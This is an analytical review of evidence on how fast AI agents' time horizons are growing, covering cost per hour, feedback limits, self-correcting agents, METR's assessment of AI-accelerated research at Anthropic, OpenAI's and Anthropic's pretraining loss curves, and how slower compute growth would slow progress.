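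Ord calculates an agent's "hourly" cost by dividing what it spends on a task at its 50% horizon by the number of hours a person would need. He took his figures from a METR chart of how each model's horizon rises with its spending limit. At their cheapest, the agents ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer. They cost much more near the limit of their abilities. Grok 4 reached $13 an hour, GPT-5 reached $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 on tasks of an hour and a half.

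Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, but he points out that the chart covers few models and that METR estimated the costs of OpenAI's models from o1's costs, which were unusually high.

A later reply found a more basic problem with Ord's method. A model's 50% horizon depends partly on its successes on tasks much longer than the horizon, so the spending limit has to be high enough to pay for those tasks too. The method can therefore divide the price of a four-hour task by a horizon of 1.6 hours. In METR's data, GPT-5 completed one- to two-hour tasks at a median cost of $1.29, while Ord's method required a limit of more than $10.

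The reply used METR's token counts to estimate the cost of successful runs near each model's horizon. For recent leading models, these runs cost roughly 3% of what a human would cost, with no upward trend in that share. The reply then counted a task as a success only if the agent completed it within a fixed fraction of the human cost. Even when that limit was 1/32 of the human cost, horizons since 2024 doubled about every three months.

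That test directly addresses Ord's question, and its result counts against his argument. The 3% figure understates the cost of using agents, because an employer also pays for failed attempts and for someone to check the results. If half of attempts fail and failures cost as much as successes, the figure doubles to 6%, which is still cheap, but checking could easily cost more than the agent.

The price of a fixed level of ability also falls over time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to a related essay by Ord, argues that it falls fast and that there is little data on the returns to reinforcement learning. Suppose it falls tenfold a year. An agent that costs ten times as much as a person when it first reaches some horizon would then match the person's cost a year later. That lag would lengthen only if each new record were more expensive relative to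 human labour than the last. If this relative cost tripled every year, the horizon at which agents match human cost would double every 5.3 months when record horizons doubled every 3.6. That would be a large slowdown, but growth would still be faster than the trend before 2024.

*Agent economics* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion using a simple model, in which an agent's chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, called the agent's half-life. On a task five half-lives long, the agent succeeds once in 32 attempts on average, so each success costs 32 times as much as an attempt. If an attempt costs 3% as much as paying a person to do the task, the agent and the person cost about the same at this length. Making attempts ten times cheaper would extend this break-even length by only two thirds, while doubling the half-life would double it.

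METR's success rates fall much more gradually than the half-life model predicts. On tasks four times as long as an agent's 50% horizon, the model predicts a 6% success rate, while a METR curve with a realistic slope gives 27%. Very long tasks are therefore less expensive than the model implies, at least when an employer can cheaply check whether the agent succeeded.

### METR's expenditure horizon

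METR has proposed a measure with cost built in, called the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which an agent improves something, such as the speed of a program, by as much as people would with the same money. The agent achieves more than people would with a smaller budget and less with a larger one. The budget covers wages, tokens and the computing time for experiments.

In July 2026, METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. METR interviewed two of the most prolific contestants and estimated that each further 1% reduction in time took about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. It then had six models work alone to improve on a March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds, starting from that record and spending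 up to $10,000 each.

| Model | Speed-up that held up on retesting | Expenditure horizon | If 1% costs people $1,000 | If 1% costs people $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | none | $0 | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | about 1% | $2,300 | $160 | $9,400 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 1.5% | $3,300 | $120 | $14,400 |

The other two models also made real progress, and the lowest horizon among the four successful models was $600. As the last two columns show, the dollar figures depend heavily on what METR assumes about people. The newer models' advantage over GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, whose apparent gains were only noise, is much clearer.

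These results give the cost argument limited support. Spending thousands of dollars on an agent produced about as much progress as one or two typical human contributions, in a contest that had taken roughly $250,000 worth of human labour. The contest's maintainer judged that only 50–60% of the two best models' speed-up came from changes worth keeping, and described most of their work as "fiddling with knobs". But experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, so cheaper tokens would have saved little. METR thinks its setup wasted a lot of these experiments, and a better one might have cut costs substantially.

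The test also left out people working with AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small METR pilot, gave participants eight hours to speed up a training script with help from one of two models. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot compared only the two models, so it doesn't measure how much either helps over working without AI. But it suggests models can keep getting more useful to researchers while still doing poorly alone.

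### Long tasks provide less feedback

Long tasks give reinforcement learning few results to learn from. An agent may get a single pass or fail for work that would take a person a month, with little indication of which of its thousands of steps were good. If compute per attempt grows in proportion to task length, the compute for a million one-hour attempts is enough for only about 6,000 one-month attempts.

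This problem is bigger at the recent pace than at the older one. Horizons that double every 3.6 months grow tenfold a year, while training compute grows four- or fivefold. A developer that always trained on tasks as long as its models' current horizon would get only 40–50% as many results each year as the year before. At the older pace, compute would roughly keep up with task length.

However, developers can train on short tasks too, and the skills learned may carry over to long ones. Many long software tasks give feedback along the way, because the agent can run tests or time its program after each change. Developers can also reuse tasks. In experiments with Qwen2.5, a family of open models, the total amount of training mattered more than the number of different problems when maths problems were scarce. Those problems were much shorter than a month-long project, so the result may not apply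 to projects of that length.

The harder problem is scoring the work at all. Newsroom America gives choosing a new research direction as an example of work where success is slow to confirm. No program can score that choice on the day the agent makes it, and a year later it may still be unclear whether another direction would have been better. Models did poorly on METR's judgment tasks in November, which fits this argument but is weak evidence about growth rates.

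METR's main trend is one of the last places this problem would appear, because METR chooses tasks that a computer can score. If the argument is right, the gap between AI performance on those tasks and on other work should widen well before any stall on METR's chart.

Evaluators face a similar shortage of feedback. Lee calculates in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000, and METR would have to find an experienced programmer willing to spend a month on it. Horizons could therefore appear to stall because METR has run out of suitable tasks, and a real slowdown could go unnoticed for months.

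### Which argument has held up best

The evidence so far supports the feedback argument best. As it predicts, models are weakest on tasks where success is hard to score, although this hasn't visibly slowed METR's main trend. Rapid gains on tasks such as designing useful evaluations would be strong evidence against the argument, especially if developers had no automatic way to score those tasks in training.

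The more aggressive versions of the catch-up argument were wrong about early 2026, but a slowdown in 2027 is still quite possible. The evidence for it would be a doubling time of six or seven months among models released since mid-2026, all measured on the same tasks, while total training compute kept growing at its usual rate. If compute growth slowed too, it would be hard to tell whether that or the end of catch-up had caused the slowdown.

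Of these arguments, Ord's argument about cost has held up worst, at least on METR's tasks. It would regain credibility if, among models released since spring 2026, time horizons measured with spending capped at a fixed fraction of human cost grew much more slowly than horizons measured without a cap. METR could check this with the token counts it already collects.

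## Reasons to expect time-horizon growth to continue or speed up

The arguments for a slowdown mostly depend on longer tasks giving an agent more chances to fail. If agents get good enough at fixing their own mistakes, that stops being true, and horizons could grow faster than any exponential. AI may also speed up the research that produces better agents, and there is some evidence that it already does.

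### A constant failure rate

Toby Ord, who made the argument about rising costs, has also proposed a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour of a task, measured by the time a human would need. If that chance is 1%, the agent completes an *n*-hour task with probability 0.99 to the power *n*, so its 50% horizon is about 69 hours and its 80% horizon is about 22 hours. Halving the failure rate to 0.5% doubles both horizons, so if developers keep cutting the failure rate by the same proportion each year, horizons grow exponentially.

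Developers might sustain exponential growth by fixing agents' mistakes one type at a time, starting with the most common. Suppose the most common type causes half of an agent's failures, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on. Fixing the first type halves the failure rate and doubles the horizon. The second type then causes half of the remaining failures, so fixing it doubles the horizon again. A company that fixes one type with each new model would get steady exponential growth, and one that uses AI to fix two types in the same time would halve its doubling time.

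The weak point is that rarer mistakes take longer to find. An agent has to work for about 1,000 hours, on average, to make a mistake that occurs once every 1,000 hours. Developers would need more and more computation to find each new type of mistake, and this shortage of feedback might slow growth on long tasks.

On METR's tasks, agents' success rates fall too gradually with task length to fit a constant failure rate. A constant rate would make an agent's 50% horizon 3.1 times its 80% horizon, but for Claude Opus 4.6 the ratio was about ten. This could be because an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task, or because some tasks are much harder than others of the same length. Differences between tasks probably explain a lot of the gap, since repeated runs on the same task usually all succeed or all fail.

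### Agents that correct their own errors

In Ord's model, a single mistake makes the whole task fail. But people working on long projects often make mistakes and fix most of them later, and an agent that can run its own tests can do the same.

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance per hour of going off track and, once off track, some chance per hour of recovering. It succeeds if it is on track when the task ends.

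| Chance of recovering, per hour | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 hours | 22 hours |
| 0.5% | 92 hours | 24 hours |
| 0.9% | 158 hours | 25 hours |
| 1% | no limit | 26 hours |
| 4% | no limit | no limit |

Over a very long task, the share of time the agent spends on track settles at *r*/(*r* + *m*), where *m* is its chance of going off track and *r* is its chance of recovering. If *r* is at least as large as *m*, that share is at least half, so the agent succeeds at least half the time on tasks of any length. The agent can reach this point without making fewer mistakes, even if it fixes them slowly. In the fourth row, it takes an average of 100 hours to recover and still has no finite 50% horizon.

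A small, steady improvement in *r* would therefore appear as a sudden, steep rise on METR's chart. The 80% horizon would hardly move at first, because it becomes unlimited only when the agent is four times as likely to recover from an error as to make one.

A related argument is that horizons must grow faster than exponentially if AI is to match successful experts on projects of every length by some date. METR measures a task's length by how long people take when they succeed, so such an AI would have no finite horizon, whereas exponential growth would still leave the horizon finite on that date. But METR's experts failed in about half of their attempts at its longer tasks, so an agent only as reliable as they were could still have a finite horizon.

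### Objections to faster-than-exponential growth

Some mistakes can't be undone. An agent may delete the only copy of some data, or misunderstand what its user wanted and never find out. If one mistake in ten is permanent, the agent in the example has a 0.1% chance per hour of failing for good. Its 50% horizon then can't exceed about 690 hours, or four months of full-time work, however well it recovers from other mistakes. To raise that limit, developers would again have to reduce a failure rate, and the horizon would grow exponentially at best.

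The record so far only weakly supports the argument. Hyperbolic curves fitted METR's data up to March 2025 much worse than an exponential did. This counts against the view that growth was already faster than exponential, but it doesn't rule out a later change that depends on agents getting better at recovering from mistakes. In Epoch AI's tests a year later, several continuously steepening curves predicted nearly as well as two straight lines.

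Specific forecasts of faster-than-exponential growth have been too high, including the curve in *AI 2027*, which a post in *tdko's Shortform* challenged using GPT-5's 80% horizon. The recovery example suggests that the 80% horizon is a poor measure for detecting such growth early, but the *AI 2027* forecast was still too high because it was about that horizon.

If growth is faster than exponential, each doubling should also take less time than the last. METR's published doubling times fell when reasoning models arrived, but the figure Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 shows no further fall. Time horizons may well eventually exceed any finite length, but these data don't show when, and any forecast date depends almost entirely on the curve the forecaster chose.

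### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI can also speed up horizon growth by helping researchers improve agents faster, even if the way agents fail doesn't change. The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's November assessment of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens for the work.

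METR's main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The choice of analysis matters about as much as the statistical error, since METR's alternative analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Overall, METR judged the recent rate to be "around twice" the earlier one.

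*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) points out that steady growth in an index like this corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons. If that relationship held, doubling the index's growth rate would halve the doubling time of the time horizons of Anthropic's models, for example from four months to two. METR hasn't published a fit that shows this, and it may have too few very long tasks to detect it.

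The evidence depends heavily on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz accepts that a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after, could explain the data from public models alone, but he argues that the internal models rule this out. dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before also matches the data quite well. He guesses that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and has only recently reached twice the old pace.

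#### Is AI the cause?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably played a larger part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

Readers can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted information that it said could help competitors move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence affected. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to put it together. According to dprkay, one Anthropic researcher quoted in the assessment favoured a non-AI explanation, but the name of that factor is redacted.

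Anthropic's own estimate was similar but sounded lower in public. In August the company reported that AI had sped up its research substantially, but had not doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two, and the gap between 1.97 and that threshold is far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

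The best alternative explanation is that Anthropic got the benefits of reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI score began growing 90% faster in April 2024, and time horizons 40% faster that October. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread, nostalgebraist comments on METR's assessment and argues that this was a speed-up at OpenAI, which then led the field. Anthropic's models showed a speed-up of about the same size, but not until late 2025.

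According to nostalgebraist, two companies each sped up once, about twofold, at different times. If AI assistance had doubled the pace on top of the gains from reasoning models, some company should now be moving four times as fast as before 2024. Nobody credited coding agents with the earlier speed-up, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

This explanation fits the public data at least as well as METR's, and the two overlap, since METR also thinks AI wasn't the main cause at first. They differ on why Anthropic's progress has stayed fast. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic should keep its new pace for a while, but there is no particular reason to expect it to accelerate again. If METR is right, better models should keep making research faster. If Anthropic's pace doubled again during 2027 without a similar jump in compute, that would be hard to explain as delayed reinforcement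 learning.

The whole field can also appear to accelerate when the leading company changes. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives revenue as an example. The leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Much of the apparent acceleration came from Anthropic's growing share of the total.

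### How much faster do researchers work?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasons:

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total. When compute normally supplies a third to a half of the growth, they have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast.
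2. Better algorithms take both researchers' work and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, the rate of improvement rises with its square root. Tripling the rate takes nine times as much work.
3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace.

Cotra estimates a very rough tenfold speed-up, meaning each researcher would do everything ten times faster. This would help much more than having ten times as many researchers. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a benefit of about 12x from the latest internal models, which she finds surprisingly close to her estimate.

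Other evidence gives lower figures. The last column below applies the first two steps of Cotra's reasoning to each one but omits the third, which would reduce them further.

| Evidence | Speed-up of researchers | Implied speed-up of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot, Claude Fable 5 compared with Opus 4.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Amount of code merged at Anthropic, spring 2026 | 2.8 | 1.3 to 1.5 |
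| Anthropic staff survey about Mythos | 4 | 1.5 to 1.7 |
| Informal reports from Anthropic staff, autumn 2026 | 12 | 2.2 to 2.6 |

The pilot is the only controlled experiment in the table. Participants using Fable 5 needed 4.4 hours to get as far as others did in eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speedup of 1.8 times. That is a large gain between two models released in the same year, and the speedup from Fable 5 over working without AI could be much larger. But the pilot was small, and its task had a clear score and quick feedback, the conditions in which agents do best.

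The second figure starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and counts for half of the value of the work, research output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or 2.8. But AI tends to write longer code for the same purpose, and if its code is 1.8 times as long, the factor falls to 2.1. It falls further if researchers use AI to write code that would not have been worth writing by hand. The calculation also leaves out any help AI gives with work other than coding, which would raise the factor.

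Only the informal reports imply a doubling, and they are the least reliable. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what staff were asked in the earlier survey and how long they spent answering. People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In a randomized trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster.

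AI tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about their effect in 2026. METR began a larger trial in August 2025, but METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) concluded that the trial's data gave an unreliable signal. Such trials can underestimate the benefit of AI because the developers who benefit most may refuse to join an experiment that sometimes makes them work without it.

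On this evidence, AI most likely makes researchers two to five times faster. That is enough for AI to have contributed a good part of Anthropic's acceleration, but probably not enough to explain a full doubling. METR's staff saw data that might justify a higher figure, though some of them had expected much less. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had forecast that AI progress would speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

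As Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report*, even the lower estimates are evidence against the view that extra research labour is almost useless without extra compute. But they don't show how far the speed-up can go before a shortage of compute for experiments stops it.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining loss provides a different kind of evidence. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The record gives the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models on a fixed set of the company's own code that the models hadn't trained on. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. A perfect predictor would score zero. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.91 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two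 and a half equally likely tokens.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives some of the values. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing major results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted a line with one bend to the 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, leaving out an unreleased one. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and between five and six months at the new one. METR's estimates of the speedup range from about four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend.

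METR calls the change very striking. Under standard scaling laws, each doubling of training compute reduces loss by less than the previous one, so progress should slow if compute grows at a steady rate. A sharp acceleration needs another cause, such as much better algorithms or a sudden increase in pretraining compute. AI help with research could have led to better algorithms, but the loss data alone can't show whether it did.

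#### A recovery from two bad years?

OpenAI's earlier progress in pretraining was unusually slow. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after pretraining. The exception was GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, and GPT-5.5 scored about the same.

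In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw argues that the bend in METR's plot mostly shows OpenAI catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a base model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. After solving its pretraining problems, the company could apply all the improvements it had saved up and train much larger models on chips it already had. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from the base model behind GPT-6.2. The largest training runs usually take three or four months, so there was time for another round of scaling.

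A rough calculation supports this. A fall from GPT-4's 0.91 in March 2023 to 0.76 sometime in 2026 averages a little over 0.04 a year, which is about twice METR's figure for the slow period and less than a third of its figure for 2026. If OpenAI has merely returned to the path it would have followed without the failures, its loss should soon fall much more slowly.

Part of the bend may also come from the measurement. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase warns that the published figures may not correct for this. A tokenizer that uses fewer, longer tokens makes each one harder to predict. If the new one used 5% fewer tokens for the same code, an equally good model would score about 0.96 instead of 0.91, enough to hide two years of progress at the old rate. That would make the flat stretch look flatter than it was but wouldn't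 produce the steep fall in 2026. Ord also worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact, and OpenAI admits its test set is small.

The data show that pretraining has not stopped yielding gains, although many people had concluded from the flat years that it had. Raschka (2026) reads OpenAI's figures the same way in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. This also weakens the case that time-horizon growth must slow once reinforcement learning has used up its easy gains, because pretraining can now contribute more than it did while horizons were growing quickly.

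#### Anthropic's curve

On 4 December, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in reply, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to METR's reading, described in Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI. METR thinks this may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies measured loss on different data, so the values themselves aren't comparable.

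Anthropic's curve bends less than OpenAI's, as one would expect if catching up explains much of OpenAI's bend, because Anthropic had less to recover. But gw's explanation is specific to OpenAI's troubles and doesn't account for an acceleration at Anthropic. If the faster fall at Anthropic is real, something else is also speeding up pretraining, and AI assistance is an obvious candidate.

### Why capability indices show no matching break

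Neither the ECI nor METR's own METR Capability Index (MCI) has a break in its trend in 2026, though one might be expected in scores on tests of ability if pretraining improved so much faster that year.

Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich of METR offered an explanation on 5 December in a research note, a format METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports. They think models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, such as a long chain of reasoning. A model that gets better at this scores higher on benchmarks even if its base model predicts text no better. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so they reflect this skill as well as the quality of the base model. The balance between the two has varied among OpenAI's models.

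Kaplan similarly says that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised the ECI scores of Anthropic's models but hardly changed their loss. OpenAI also says that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't reduce a model's perplexity.

On this explanation, OpenAI's models improved before 2026 mainly by learning to reason for longer, and since then more of the improvement has come from pretraining. The indices rose steadily throughout because pretraining contributed more as the gains from longer reasoning weakened. If so, the trend has continued through another change in what drives it, which is a good reason to expect time horizons to keep growing but little reason to expect their growth to speed up sevenfold, or perhaps at all.

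METR could test the idea by allowing every model only a small, fixed number of output tokens. If the idea is right, scores for OpenAI's models should barely rise between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from GPT-4.5, and climb steeply afterwards.

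## How much slower computing growth would slow AI progress

Slower growth in computing power would slow AI progress, but how much depends on whether algorithms can keep improving without that growth. In a simple model that Whitfill and colleagues built in November 2025, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons.

### Why horizons would grow in proportion to compute

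The model makes two assumptions. The first is that a time horizon depends only on effective compute, which is training compute *C* multiplied by *A*, the gain from better algorithms. The second is that developers improve algorithms by running experiments, and that improvements get harder to find as algorithms get better. If *E* is the compute they use for experiments, then:

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *E*ᵃ / *A*ᵇ

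Here *k* is a constant, *a* measures how much extra experiments help, and *b* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Researchers don't appear in the equation because the model is built on the assumption that compute, not people, limits research.

The result follows in four steps:

1. *A* can grow at a steady rate only if *E*ᵃ and *A*ᵇ grow equally fast. On a logarithmic scale, *A* must therefore grow *a*/*b* times as fast as *E*.
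2. If training and experiments take fixed shares of R&D compute, *C* and *E* grow at the same rate *g*. Effective compute then grows at *g* × (1 + *a*/*b*).
3. If 1% more effective compute lengthens horizons by *s*%, horizons grow at *s* × *g* × (1 + *a*/*b*).
4. From 2019 to 2025, horizons and R&D compute both grew at roughly constant rates, so *s* must have been roughly constant too. If it stays constant, horizon growth is proportional to compute growth.

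Suppose compute grows fourfold a year, which is two doublings, and horizons double every seven months. If compute growth falls to one doubling a year, horizons double every 14 months. Going from 12 hours, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, to a work-month of 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings, which would take about 53 months instead of 27.

| Growth of compute per year | Doubling time, starting from 7 months | 12 hours to a work-month | Doubling time, starting from 3.6 months | 12 hours to a work-month |
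|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 7 months | 27 months | 3.6 months | 14 months |
| 3 times | 8.8 months | 34 months | 4.5 months | 17 months |
| 2 times | 14 months | 53 months | 7.2 months | 27 months |
| 1.5 times | 24 months | 91 months | 12 months | 47 months |

The last row is roughly what developers would get if their budgets stopped growing and chips kept improving at the recent rate of 49% a year.

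These figures assume that the slowdown starts immediately. If compute growth halved a year from now, only the time left after that year would double. At the seven-month pace, AI would reach the work-month horizon about 15 months late rather than 27. The same slowdown delays distant milestones more than near ones, and 80% horizons more than 50% horizons, because they require more growth from today's level.

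### A test on open models and a forecast

If *s* is constant, models built with the same algorithms should lie on a straight line when horizon is plotted against training compute, both on logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two open families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mainly in size and training compute. They fitted one slope to 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each pairing of family and benchmark. The shared slope explained most of the remaining variation, with an R² of 0.906.

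The points flattened somewhat at the top. One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the ratio of text to model size varied, and that ratio affects how efficiently training uses compute. When the team replaced each model's compute with the least that could have reached the same loss, R² rose to 0.949. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute multiplies the horizon by 2.8.

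This is fairly weak support. It covers only two model families, and the team inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks. The team ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, but less carefully than METR usually does. A curve with diminishing returns (R² of 0.972) also fits better than the straight line.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, which The Information reported in September 2025. In those projections, compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. The slowdown delays a one-month horizon at 50% success from 2029 to 2033, and one at 80% success by seven years. It delays a one-week horizon at 50% success by about two years with the straight line and seven years with the curve. The curve's small bend, which the data can barely detect, therefore adds about five years to the two-year delay that the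 slowdown causes with the straight line.

The forecast also uses a doubling time of seven months as its baseline. If horizons instead kept doubling every 3.6 months from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, they would reach a work-month in spring 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. The slowdown would then delay only horizons longer than a work-month.

### Does the premise of constant growth still hold?

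The premise no longer holds for time horizons. *METR Time Horizons* notes that they have doubled about twice as fast since 2024, but the known figures for compute show no comparable jump.

Under the model's equations, with a slope of 0.45 and compute growing fourfold a year, a seven-month doubling time requires algorithms to become about 3.5 times as efficient each year, and a 3.6-month doubling time requires about 40 times. If algorithms are still improving 3.5-fold a year, a 3.6-month doubling time means the slope must have roughly doubled, to about 0.9.

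A steeper slope is plausible because reinforcement learning changed what developers get from their compute. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, yet METR's time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes to 5.9 hours. The test on Llama and Qwen measured the benefit of larger training runs, which were not the main source of OpenAI's progress over that period.

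If the slope has risen permanently, the proportional rule still applies, and halving compute growth would give a doubling time of 7.2 months. But if the faster pace came from reinforcement learning catching up with pretraining, horizons would eventually return to doubling every seven months, and halving compute growth would make that 14 months. These two forecasts differ by about as much as the compute slowdown itself would change the doubling time.

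The recent acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining, which Cotra and Denain measured, doesn't fit steady growth in compute and algorithms either. If gw is right that OpenAI was partly catching up by using chips it already had, its pretraining compute jumped even though its total supply did not. That would fit the view that compute limits progress. It would also mean that outsiders can't infer the compute used to train a model from the company's total.

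### How fast algorithms improve and how much they need scale

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how quickly algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. Some come from Anson Ho of Epoch AI and his colleagues, and others from a team led by Hans Gundlach.

| Estimate | What it covers | Efficiency gain per year | Time to halve the compute needed |
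|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Pretraining at small scale | 1.5 times | 21 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Pretraining at the largest scale | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining | 3 times | 8 months |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | All of training | 3.5 times | 7 months |
| Ho, 2026 | All of training | 10 times | 4 months |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists Ho and colleagues' 2024 figure alongside two similar ones, a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's Dario Amodei and an estimate of about threefold from another study by Gundlach's team. The agreement on three- or fourfold a year is less solid than it looks, because researchers usually can't observe algorithmic progress directly and instead attribute to it whatever improvement compute doesn't explain. The 95% confidence interval for Whitfill and colleagues'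 figure runs from about twofold to 37-fold a year.

Gundlach's results raise a bigger problem for forecasting the effects of a compute slowdown. If new algorithms help large training runs much more than small ones, part of what looks like algorithmic progress is a benefit of growing compute. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of training compute and *A*, which represents algorithmic ideas. If both are 10, capability is 100. Raising *A* to 1,000 leaves capability at 100, but doubling compute as well raises it to 400. In this example, progress would stop soon after compute stopped growing, however good researchers' ideas were.

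They also offer the more hopeful explanation that developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they knew their runs would get larger. If compute stopped growing, developers would have good reason to look for algorithms that make better use of a fixed amount, as academic researchers with small budgets already do.

Some evidence suggests that AI can still improve a lot on a fixed training budget. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined the public training recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, using at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year. This rate is slower than most estimates for leading models.

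However, the people who produced the 2025 recipes and datasets had much more computing power for their research than their predecessors in 2019. The experiment held the size of the training run constant, but not the computing power available for research. The runs were also about 50 million times smaller than Grok 4's, and Patel and Han scored them on fairly easy questions.

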